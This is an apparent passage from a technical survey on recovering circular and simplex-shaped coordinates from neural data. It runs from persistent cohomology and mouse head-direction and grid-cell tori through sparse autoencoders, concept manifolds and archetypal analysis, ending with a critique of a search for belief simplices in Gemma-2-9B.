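Software usually approximates the balls with a simpler rule, which links any two points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and fills in every triangle whose three sides are links. For example, if six points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 1 apart, points two steps apart are 1.73 apart, and opposite points are 2 apart. When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, there are six separate pieces. At 1, six links join them into a single loop. At 1.73, points two steps apart link up, the triangles fill in and the loop vanishes, so the loop's bar runs from 1 to 1.73.

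At that same moment the triangles form the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a void until opposite points link at 2. The void produces a second, shorter bar, which comes from the linking rule and not from the shape of the circle. Researchers have no settled test for how long a bar must be to count. Some look for the largest gap in the list of bar lengths, and others compare the bars with those from scrambled data.

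### From a loop to an angle

A bar shows that a loop exists but doesn't show where any point lies on it. Persistent cohomology, a closely related calculation, gives the same bars and also assigns each link the number of full turns that a step along it adds. The turns must cancel around any filled triangle, because a path around a filled triangle doesn't go around the hole. Mathematicians call this assignment of numbers a cocycle.

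Suppose the six points are numbered from 0 to 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.2, so that only neighbours are linked. The theory of bars requires arithmetic in which division always works, so the software uses remainders after division by a prime number, such as 47. In this example, it might return 46 for the link from point 0 to point 5, and 0 for the other five links. The next step, called lifting, replaces each remainder with the integer closest to zero that has the same remainder, so 46 becomes −1. A step from point 0 to point 5 then subtracts one turn, and a step from 5 back to 0 adds one, so a walk through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and back to 0 adds up to one turn. Lifting can fail for a few unusual shapes, and the remedy is to try another prime.

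So far the whole turn sits on a single link. To spread it out, the algorithm chooses a number $f$ for each point and replaces the value $\alpha(ab)$ on the link from $a$ to $b$ with

$$\bar\alpha(ab)=\alpha(ab)+f(b)-f(a)$$

It picks the $f$ that minimizes the sum of the squared $\bar\alpha$ values. The $f$ terms cancel on any closed walk, so the six values still add up to 1, which is one turn. The sum of their squares is therefore smallest when each is 1/6. If we set $f$ to 0 at point 0, it is 1/6 at point 1, 2/6 at point 2, and so on up to 5/6 at point 5. On the last link, from 5 to 0, the formula gives 1 + 0 − 5/6, which is also 1/6.

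The circular coordinate is the fractional part of $f$:

$$\theta(a)=f(a)\bmod 1$$

In degrees, the six points get 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300. The zero point and the direction of travel are arbitrary.

Least squares gives every link the same weight, whatever its length. Suppose the points are actually at 0°, 45°, 90°, 165°, 225° and 285°. With $\varepsilon$ at 1.3, only neighbours are linked, and the algorithm returns the same six evenly spaced angles as before. It places the first and third points 120° apart, although they are actually 90° apart. Dividing each squared term by the length of its link reduces the 120° to 92°.

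In large samples the bias is reversed. A dense stretch of the ring contains many more links, and each link penalizes change in the angle, so the angle changes too slowly there. If half of a ring is twice as dense as the other half, the angle covers only about a fifth of a full turn across the denser half. *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023) reweights the calculation to reduce this effect.

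The coordinate also depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. On a noisy circle of 400 points, de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson obtained a coordinate very close to the true angle at $\varepsilon=0.4$. At $\varepsilon=0.14$ they found several loops, and one with a short bar gave a coordinate that wrapped around a small gap in the data. According to *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024), a point with no links gets an arbitrary angle.

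The method also works on data with no visible ring. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson applied it to 657 images of a cube turning around one axis, with each image stored as a list of 120,000 numbers. They gave the algorithm the images without their order, and the angle it returned followed the cube's true rotation through one full turn.

### A ring in the mouse brain

Laplacian eigenmaps can show the ring formed by the activity of mouse head-direction cells, but they don't give the angle around it. Another team of neuroscientists began with persistent homology, using recordings from seven mice of cells in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a brain region that tracks head direction. The mice foraged freely in an open space, so their behaviour varied in at least five ways: two coordinates of location, head direction, speed and rate of turning.

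The researchers call their method spline parameterization, after the spline, a curve made by joining simple segments. It has six steps:

1. Treat the cells' firing rates at each moment as a point, with one dimension per cell.
2. Use persistent homology to find the pieces, loops and voids in the cloud of points.
3. Estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension.
4. Fit a spline with the same dimension and the same holes.
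5. Assign coordinates that change smoothly along the spline.
6. Give each recorded state the coordinate of the nearest point on the spline.

One loop had a far longer bar than any other, and there was no sign of a torus or anything more complicated. The researchers fitted a closed curve, usually through 12 anchor points, and penalized its length to keep it from wandering. They measured position as distance along the curve from an arbitrary starting point and scaled the full circuit to 360°. The ring twists through many dimensions, so PCA often failed to show it.

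None of the six steps uses the measured head direction. The researchers used it afterwards to choose the decoded angle's zero point and the direction in which it increases, and the decoded and measured angles then matched closely. Good decoding required enough cells, though. For the more detailed analyses, the researchers kept only the three mice whose decoding error was below about 29°, and that selection did rely on the measured angle.

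In one session, the ring coordinate accounted for about 94% of the covariance between cells, compared with 75% for the measured head direction. The ring coordinate may be closer to the animal's own sense of direction, which can be mistaken or change before the head turns. Errors in tracking the head could also explain part of the difference.

To test whether the ring's thickness reflected a second variable, the researchers simulated cells that responded only to the ring coordinate, with independent noise as large as in the real cells. The simulated cloud was about as thick as the real one, and the covariance left after removing the ring coordinate had little discernible pattern. This makes a second variable larger than the noise unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected.

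A second variable appeared under different conditions. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) recorded up to 255 cells at once in three mice while manipulating a visual landmark. The activity was roughly one-dimensional while the landmark stayed put, but when it disappeared and came back 90° away, the radius of the ring changed as well. The radius closely followed the cells' total activity, which they call network gain, and a larger drop in gain went with a faster realignment to the landmark. They found the extra coordinate by training a network on the measured head direction with one variable left free, so the analysis was partly supervised. Their finding still limits the earlier result to the conditions in which the mice were recorded.

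During sleep, without any input from the surroundings, the ring again persisted in the REM stage, and the angle drifted along it like a random walk. In non-REM sleep the states formed a cone instead, with direction running around it and the overall firing rate increasing from tip to rim. The ring doesn't depend on sight either, since *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports a similar one in blind mice.

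### Equal spacing along the ring

Persistent homology can't determine how quickly the coordinate should change along a ring, because stretching one part and squeezing another leaves the loop intact. The researchers chose to measure by length along the curve, which was not guaranteed to match head angle. If half the ring had represented only a few directions, there would still have been a ring with the same long bar, but its coordinate would have been ahead of the head angle in some places and behind it in others.

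The close match without any rescaling therefore showed that equal turns of the head change the activity by equal distances. Theorists had reason to expect this, because a circuit that tracks direction by adding up turning movements must shift its state by the same amount for a given turning signal, wherever it starts.

The even spacing depends on how the researchers measured distance. They took square roots of the firing rates and usually reduced the data to three dimensions with Isomap before fitting the curve. Isomap is unlikely to have created the even spacing, because fitting the curve in the original space gave a slightly better match in two of the three mice. An artificial network might well space directions unevenly, for example if its task required finer distinctions among some of them. Length along its ring would then still be a valid coordinate, but a distorted measure of direction.

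### Two angles and the torus

Two independent angles trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If it is cut along two circles, it opens into a square in which each edge continues at the opposite edge. The barcode of a torus should have one long bar for its single connected piece, two for its loops and one for the void it encloses.

Grid cells help rats and mice keep track of their location, and their activity lies on a torus even when the animal moves through a flat room. Each cell fires at many places that form a triangular lattice. The lattices of cells in a group called a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. When the animal walks one spacing along one lattice direction, the whole module returns to its earlier state. The same happens in a second direction, so the module's activity has two circular coordinates.

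Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, analyzed six modules of 65 to 149 grid cells each, recorded from three rats. They kept the 15,000 moments of highest activity, reduced the data to six principal components, and then thinned the 15,000 points to 1,200. In a square enclosure, all six modules had the four bars expected of a torus. Each bar was longer than any in 1,000 scrambled copies of the data, made by shifting each cell's record by a different random time. The shifts preserve each cell's own firing pattern over time but destroy its coordination with the other cells.

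In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than position in the room did. The torus was also present in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, so the second coordinate need not come from the recorded behaviour. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations also play a key role in whether the torus appears.

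Bars alone don't prove that a shape is a torus, because a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same four bars. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the bars are sufficient if the shape is a two-sided surface without edges or singular points. As further evidence, Gardner and colleagues computed both angles and found that the vast majority of cells each fired around a single place on the torus.

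For a torus, the algorithm may return two angles that are hard to interpret. If $u$ and $v$ are the natural angles, then $u$ and $u+v$ describe the torus equally well, since subtracting the first from the second recovers $v$. The coefficients in these combinations must be whole numbers. Half of $u$, for instance, would change by only half a turn over a full circuit, so it would have to jump to return to its starting value.

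Scoccola, Gakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal Coordinates*, look for the combination of coordinates that stretches the links least, measured by the sum of the squared link values. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each have a sum of 1 and vary in perpendicular directions. Then $u+v$ has a sum of 2, so they would choose the pair $(u,v)$, which totals 2, over $(u,u+v)$, which totals 3. For grid cells, the best pair isn't perpendicular. Gardner and colleagues found that the cells' two angles ran in directions 60° apart, as expected for a triangular lattice. Such a lattice has three equally good directions, so which two to use is a convention.

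The 60° angle also causes trouble for methods that look for independent coordinates. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, combined Isomap with independent component analysis on simulated grid cells. The combination failed on the triangular lattice but recovered the torus when they made the lattice square. UMAP can embed data directly on a torus, but its coordinates corresponded poorly to the lattice.

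### What noise and gaps do to a loop

Removing one point from the ring of six leaves a gap of 1.73. The triangles fill in at that same distance, so the loop never appears. With one point removed from a ring of twelve, the loop appears at 1.00 instead of 0.52 and still vanishes at 1.73.

A stray point at the centre of the circle is just as harmful, because it is 1 away from every other point. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, it links to all of them and fills in the loop. The head-direction researchers found persistent homology very sensitive to such outliers, and for noisy data they first removed the 20% of points with the fewest close neighbours.

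More subtly, noise in many dimensions shortens the bar. In the earlier example, a ring of radius 1 lies in a 64-dimensional residual stream, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every entry. The noise adds about 1.28 to the average squared distance between two states. States that would otherwise almost coincide are now typically about 1.1 apart, and those that were 1.73 apart are about 2.1 apart, so the bar is roughly half as long. Projecting the data onto the two directions that contain the ring removes almost all of this noise, which is one reason to run PCA first. Gardner and colleagues found they needed such a reduction to demonstrate the torus firmly.

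Kang and colleagues used simulated cells to measure how much data the method needs. About 20 idealized grid cells were enough to find the torus reliably, and realistic noise in the firing raised this to about 80. Extra cells didn't help when the cells' lattices differed too much from one another, or when the lattice spacing was larger than the enclosure, so that the animal could never complete a circuit of the torus.

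Mixing in other cells was less harmful. Kang and colleagues still found the torus as long as there were fewer than twice as many unrelated cells as grid cells. Two sets of circular variables are harder to find together. The analysis could recover all three angles when grid cells and head-direction cells were present in similar numbers, but when one population dominated, it recovered only that population's structure. Combining two grid-cell modules requires the animal to visit many combinations of positions on both tori, which a small enclosure may not allow.

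### Loops in artificial networks

One of these simulations is encouraging for artificial networks, where a single entry of an internal state usually means little. Kang and colleagues replaced individual cells with random weighted sums of several cells. The mixtures no longer showed a lattice, but the success rate hardly depended on how many cells went into each. The method uses only the distances between states, which random mixing roughly preserves.

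Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, apply persistent homology to the internal states of trained classifiers. They track only connected pieces because they want to know at which layers the classes separate, and a loop would describe the shape of a single class. They note that other researchers have used loops to study the internal geometry of large language models, where days of the week are an obvious candidate for a ring. Finding a loop is easier than showing that the angle around it corresponds to a variable. In the mouse studies, researchers computed an angle for every state and compared it with a measured direction. Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, stress that a recovered angle stays abstract until a researcher makes such a match.

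*CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) provides software for brain recordings. The software computes barcodes, compares them with shuffled data and extracts circular coordinates. It accepts any dense table of activity, so it should also work on a neural network's internal states.

A loop could easily be misleading in a network that encodes beliefs. The belief fractal of Mess3 has a hole at its centre, so persistent homology would probably find a loop there, and the algorithm would return an angle around the hole. That angle would indicate which hidden states the observer favours but not how strongly. Specifying the belief requires two barycentric coordinates, neither of which is circular.

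## Finding one variable among the many in a large language model

The transformers in the Mess3 experiments tracked one hidden variable, or at most a handful. A large language model tracks the topic, the grammar, the speaker, the position in the line and many other variables, all in a single residual stream vector at each token. A researcher has to separate a variable from the rest before recovering a coordinate for it.

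### A sum of points on many manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe such a vector as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i$$

Here $x$ is the internal state, $\mathcal M_i$ is the manifold for the $i$-th variable, $m_i$ is the point on that manifold representing the variable's current value, and $S$ is the small set of variables active at that token. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the older linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept has its own direction. Bhalla and colleagues treat the formula as a working assumption.

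If the formula is roughly right, methods that start from distances between states will fail on the whole cloud of states. Suppose four variables are active at each token, and each contributes a vector that averages zero and has a typical length of 1. We want to recover one of them, the day of the week, whose values form a ring. Two states with the same day but unrelated values of the other three variables are typically √6, or 2.4, apart, because each of those variables adds about 2 to the squared distance. Two states at opposite points of the ring are typically √10, or 3.2, apart. A state's nearest neighbours are therefore states with similar values of most of the variables, and a neighbour graph follows the combined manifold of all four. The set of active variables also changes from token to token. With 48 variables, there are 194,580 possible sets of four, each with its own combined manifold.

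PCA has a similar problem, because it finds whatever varies most. The hidden variable that Jerpelea planted in ordinary-looking text has eight values arranged in a ring and moves only between neighbours. Jerpelea averaged the trained network's states for each value, using only tokens from before the variable first changed. The top two principal components of the eight averages showed no ring, but a search that used the known order found a plane in which the averages trace one. That ring accounts for 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders would. Jerpelea suggests that the ring was hard to see because ordinary features of language take up most of the residual stream.

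Two methods can isolate a variable, but both require the researcher to name it first. One is to change only that variable in the input. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", changed only the number, and ran PCA on the states at the last token. The states for temperatures lay along a line, those for days of the week on a circle, and those for years on a helix. The other method uses labels. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) takes the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and searches for functions of the date that a linear readout can predict from the states of Llama 2 7B. It treats everything else in each state as an unrelated nuisance term. Together, the functions trace a curve for time.

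### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders try to split the sum without labels. A sparse autoencoder converts an internal state $x$ into a long list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW),\qquad \hat x=zD$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $D$ is a direction of length one, and researchers call a direction, together with its entry in $z$, a feature. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimize

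$$\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda R(z)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that grows with the activity in $z$. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The dictionary is much larger than the state. For the 4,096 numbers in Llama's residual stream, Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 features.

This objective does not guarantee that the learned directions are the ones the network uses, so the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls them candidate estimates. In some cases, no amount of training could fix this. If two directions always appear together in the data and in equal amounts, storing their sum as one feature reconstructs every state just as well with fewer active entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a sparse autoencoder does not reveal a unique set of features.

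### Capture, tiling and dilution

Features are straight directions, and a manifold may be curved. Bhalla and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder captures a manifold if a small fixed group of features rebuilds every point on it. More exactly, there must be a group $S^*$, no larger than the manifold's linear dimension, for which

$$\Bigl\lVert x_m-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x_m)D_i\Bigr\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

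at every point $x_m$ of the manifold. The entries of $z$ for that group then change smoothly as the point moves, so they can serve as coordinates.

The alternative is to tile the manifold with many local features, each active on one stretch of it. A ring for the days of the week might have one feature per day. Dilution lies between these extremes. Several features are active at each point, the active set shifts gradually along the manifold, and no small group of features captures the whole manifold. All three arrangements can reconstruct the states accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them.

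When should we expect capture? Bhalla and colleagues adapt a classical theorem about sparse codes. Suppose the manifold has linear dimension $k$, and the dictionary contains $k$ features that span the same straight directions. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two features in the dictionary. If

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the autoencoder rebuilds points on the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, then an ideal decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. For a flat ring, $k$ is 2, and every pair of features must be at least 71 degrees apart. For a curve like the one that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts, with a linear dimension of about six, the minimum is 85 degrees.

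These conditions are demanding. The theorem assumes that the right $k$ features exist, but does not show that training will find them. It also replaces the trained encoder with an idealized search through the dictionary. Real dictionaries contain near-duplicates. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that, for the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of features have a neighbour that points almost the same way. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) points out that non-negative entries confine a group of features to a cone. Two features can reach only the wedge between them, so a ring centred on the origin needs at least three.

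Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew the manifolds. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Swiss rolls, in six versions each, and placed all 48 in random directions of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features and between 3 and 25 active at a time. To measure how well the features captured each manifold, they kept only as many features as the manifold's linear dimension and checked how well these reconstructed its contribution to the data.

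Setting the number of active features to about four captured the manifolds best. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with more, redundant features fired at every point. Even the best setting can't have captured most of the manifolds completely, because it allows only one feature for each active manifold, and the manifolds have an average linear dimension of about 2.6. The test was also uncrowded, since all 48 manifolds together need 126 directions and 128 were available. Researchers generally assume that language models, by contrast, represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

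In Llama 3.1 8B, sparse autoencoders diluted known manifolds across many features. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens, then added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance in a known manifold. The total variance explained kept rising well after the number of features passed the manifold's linear dimension, then levelled off. On the manifold for years, some features peaked every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others tracked the decade.

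Features from different autoencoders matched poorly one by one, but the coordinate systems they formed together on any given manifold agreed closely. The manifold therefore seems more stable than the features that cover it.

### Grouping features by when they fire

In both of the clean cases, grouping features that point in similar directions fails to identify which ones share a manifold. Under capture, the features that span a manifold may be perpendicular, like the two axes of a plane. Under tiling, features on opposite sides of a ring point in nearly opposite directions. The approach is better suited to dense tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* argues that features for neighbouring stretches should then be almost parallel, and a chain of close neighbours could link the whole ring.

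Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which features fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Bigr)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ when all the others are held fixed. If $J_{ij}$ is 0.5, switching feature $j$ on multiplies the odds that feature $i$ is active by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If $J_{ij}$ is −0.5, it divides the odds by the same amount.

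Holding the others fixed removes many misleading correlations. Features for rain and for umbrellas may fire together only because both accompany a feature for weather, in which case the coupling between them is zero. Each arrangement of features also leaves its own pattern of signs:

| Arrangement | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the linear dimension | Mostly positive |
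| Tiling by local features | Much larger | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed |

Features that tile a manifold exclude one another, which is as informative as firing together, so the procedure groups features by the strength of their couplings and ignores the sign. It then keeps the groups whose activity PCA can describe with a few directions. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly with roughly 8 to 16 active features. In Llama, the procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

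The evidence that the Ising model beats simpler measures is limited. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three sets, but so did the plain probability that one feature fires given that another does. Similarity of direction did not separate them. Grouping is also least reliable under dilution, which appears to occur in real autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after the fact a workaround.

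### Regions and blocks

A different response is to change the basic unit from a direction to something with room for a coordinate. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the space of internal states into regions and gives each region a few axes of its own:

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz_k+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its axes, $z_k$ gives the state's coordinates within the region, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Fitting the model means finding the centres, axes and noise level that make the recorded states most probable. The fitted model then gives the probability that a new state came from each region.

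Shafran and colleagues fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten axes each, to states from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a theme such as film genres. Larger concepts spread over several regions. Of 670 sampled regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. Each region is in effect a separate chart, and the data determine its axes only up to a rotation. A coordinate for a concept that spans several regions would therefore require a further step to join the charts.

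The mixture also assumes that each state comes from one region, which conflicts with the additive formula. Suppose a state is $m_1+m_2$, and the mixture has one region for each manifold. Its probabilities for the regions add up to one, so it can only produce a weighted average such as $(m_1+m_2)/2$, which is half as long as the true state. A separate region for every combination would avoid this, but there are far too many combinations.

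Fel and colleagues compared mixtures of factor analysers with sparse autoencoders on artificial sums of manifolds. They matched each manifold to one unit of each method and measured how much of the manifold's contribution that unit rebuilt. The mixtures scored an average R² of 0.38 and the sparse autoencoders 0.53. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised the mixtures' score to 0.88, so the mixtures had found the right subspaces but combined them wrongly. On real states, Bhalla and colleagues report that such a mixture explained about 55% of the variance in Llama, against at least 84% for their sparse autoencoders. Shafran and colleagues nevertheless found the mixtures' parts easier to interpret, and the mixtures did better than sparse autoencoders at isolating variables such as a city's continent. Mixtures may therefore be useful for picking out broad categories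 even if they can't split the sum properly.

Fel and colleagues propose block-sparse featurizers, which still represent each state as a sum. They divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions, allow negative entries, and rebuild each state from the few blocks with the largest total activity. The norm of a block's entries indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the entries locate the state within the concept, up to a rotation. On the same artificial data, three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97. The comparison puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage because each of their units is a single direction, which can't rebuild a manifold that needs several.

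The most persuasive real example comes from Inception-v1, where earlier work had found separate neurons for curves at different angles. A single block represented all the angles as one ring. Most of the ring's variance lay in three planes, in which it winds around once, twice and three times respectively, like the rippled ring described earlier. In DINOv3, another vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available.

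Most of this evidence comes from image models, and a block large enough to represent a whole manifold may not learn one. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) tries to fix this by using annotated objects during training, so it relies partly on labels. When a block does isolate one variable, its contribution forms an ordinary low-dimensional point cloud, and a researcher can apply Isomap or circular coordinates to it as in a small network.

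### Fitting a simplex

For beliefs, the expected shape is a simplex, and the coordinates we want are barycentric. Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced a method for this kind of fit in 1994, after a project on ozone pollution needed a few prototypical days to simulate because its computer model was so slow. Archetypal analysis, as Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, define it, approximates each data point $x_n$ as a mixture of $K$ corners, or archetypes, and builds each archetype $a_k$ as a mixture of data points:

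$$x_n\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{nk}\,a_k,\qquad a_k=\sum_n c_{kn}\,x_n$$

The weights $s_{nk}$ for each point are non-negative and sum to one, so they are barycentric coordinates. The weights $c_{kn}$ for each archetype satisfy the same constraints. The algorithm reduces the total squared error by alternating between improving the $s_{nk}$ with the archetypes fixed and improving the archetypes with the $s_{nk}$ fixed.

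With more than one archetype, the best positions lie on the outer boundary of the data, which makes the method sensitive to outliers. Alcacer and colleagues warn that the algorithm can settle on the wrong corners and that there is no clear rule for choosing $K$. The method will fit a triangle to any data. When given images of the handwritten digit 9, it returned corners for narrow upright, narrow sloping and wide upright nines, although there is no reason to think those images encode a probability distribution.

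The fitting error offers some protection. If the data fill a disc, the largest triangle inside it covers only 41% of the area, so many points fall outside the triangle. But this protection weakens when the method can bend the data.

van Dijk, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks*, introduced AANet for simplices that have become curved. It is an autoencoder that compresses each point to $K-1$ numbers and sets the last coordinate to one minus their sum. Penalties during training keep all $K$ coordinates non-negative, and a decoder rebuilds the point from them. To find a corner, the researcher sets one coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0, and decodes the result. In a test on 2,000 points from a triangle projected onto a sphere, five other methods lost the corners as the curvature increased, and AANet kept finding them. The same flexibility would let it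 bend a disc into a triangle, since corners don't survive a general relabelling. A good fit from AANet is therefore weaker evidence for a real simplex than an equally good fit from the linear method.

Neither method can find hidden states that the beliefs never approach. Suppose a process has two hidden states, but its symbols are so ambiguous that the observer's probability for the first state always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. Archetypal analysis would place its corners at those two extremes, so a belief of 0.65 would get a coordinate of 0.75, and a belief of 0.8 would get a coordinate of 1, as if the observer were certain. The error is small in Mess3, where beliefs come close to certainty, but nobody knows how large it would be in ordinary text. AANet's corners can lie outside the data. Van Dijk and colleagues pull them closer by adding random noise to the coordinates during training, so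 the corners' final position depends partly on the amount of noise.

### Looking for belief simplices in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson uses AANet to fit the simplices in a search for belief geometry. The procedure sorts the dictionary's directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. At each token where at least one of a group's features is active, it sums the contributions of that group's features to get a point. It then fits AANet to each group's points with different numbers of corners, and keeps a number if adding more corners improves the fit only slightly.

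Sorting features by subspace is better than comparing their directions pair by pair, because it can assign two perpendicular features to the same plane. But it provides no basis for grouping features under perfect capture, because any three perpendicular features fit a three-dimensional subspace equally well.

The first test used a small transformer with three layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Its training data combined three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, as in the five-process experiment by Shai and colleagues. The network predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The best setting produced six groups of features. Five matched one process each, and the sixth was noise. A linear readout from the groups to the true belief geometry had R² values of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the Mess3 processes and 0.58 and 0.55 for the Bloch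 Walks, with a mean of 0.61. AANet correctly chose three corners for every Mess3 process.

This is a success, because the network mixed all five signals into a single token and a single vector. But Levinson tried many levels of sparsity and reports the one with the best recovery. Choosing that level presumably required knowing the true beliefs, and there is no comparable known answer for Gemma.

Levinson took the 16,384 features of a public sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and divided them into 512 groups, then separately into 768. Thirteen groups, of 4 to 26 features each, looked enough like a simplex to examine further. Eleven had three corners and two had four. For comparison, Levinson sorted the features at random into groups of the same sizes, and only three of these passed the same screening.

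The main test was whether a state's position in the simplex predicts the next token better than the group's best single feature does. Levinson took the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most and fitted a linear model for each, once from the barycentric coordinates and once from each feature alone. Five of the 13 real groups passed, either on states near the corners or on states in the interior. The table gives the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates did better, and the steering scores discussed below.

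| Group | Features | Near the corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Null 512_138 | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| Null 512_345 | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Null 768_310 | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

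Passing the test does not rule out a group of features that merely tile different contexts. Levinson argues that it does, because the best single feature in such a group would already hold all the useful information. But suppose there are three kinds of context, with one feature for each and no mixtures. Any single feature can separate only one kind from the other two, whereas barycentric coordinates identify all three, so the coordinates would predict better even though the network held no graded belief. The test compares a triangle's two free coordinates with one feature, and a comparison with the best pair of features would be fairer. Wins in the interior are harder to explain away than wins near the corners, which makes 512_181 and 512_504 the strongest candidates on this test.

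The contrast with the null groups is also weaker than it looks. If five of the 16 groups passed at random, all five would be among the 13 real groups 29% of the time. Two of the three null groups are also about twice as large as any real group, so their mixtures had to beat the best of around 50 features.

Levinson's text and tables also disagree in places. Levinson writes that no null group passed on either set of states. According to the caption of the main results table, one passed in the interior, but the table's rows list a p-value of 1.00 there for all three. The caption may be left over from an earlier version. The appendix also lists different win rates near the corners for two null groups, 2% and 16% instead of 6% and 22%, although neither version is close to passing. For 512_229, the interior p-value is roughly zero in the text but 0.003 in the table, which would miss the 0.001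 threshold Levinson uses in the appendix. The total of five passes stands either way, since that group also passed near the corners.

Levinson then pushed the residual stream towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. Only eight real groups had corners described clearly enough for this test. They scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only 768_596 scored higher than the best null group. It was also the only group to do well on both prediction and steering, but the other four groups that passed the prediction test did not qualify for the steering test.

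The corners of 768_596 seem to correspond to third, first and second person, but the second-person corner is doubtful. The judging model could hardly recognize text from near it, with an accuracy score of 0.069, even though 78% of the near-corner examples were there. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and thinks it may represent a common default state. Without it, the triangle becomes a line between first and third person, and Levinson had excluded two-corner shapes from the search because they can't be distinguished from an ordinary linear feature. In the interior, the coordinates also predicted slightly worse than a constant guess, with a mean R² of −0.003 against 0.093 for the best feature.

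The coordinates for 512_181 predicted better for every token in both sets of states, with a mean R² of 0.61 against 0.54 near the corners, but nobody has found a clear meaning for them. Levinson suggests that the 26 features of 512_181 may track several overlapping distinctions instead of one hidden variable.

Levinson argues that to settle such cases, researchers need text for which they can check the position in the simplex. Jerpelea's planted variable nearly meets this need, because the exact belief of an ideal observer is known at every token. The variable has eight values, but Levinson's search stopped at seven corners, so the procedure would need a small extension to handle it.

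## Patterns that the method or the sampling creates

An artefact is a pattern that would appear even if the claimed structure were absent. For example, three random groups of features passed Levinson's screening for belief simplices. The same pattern can be an artefact for one claim and good evidence for another, so we need to specify the claim before judging whether a pattern is an artefact.

### Arcs from a random walk

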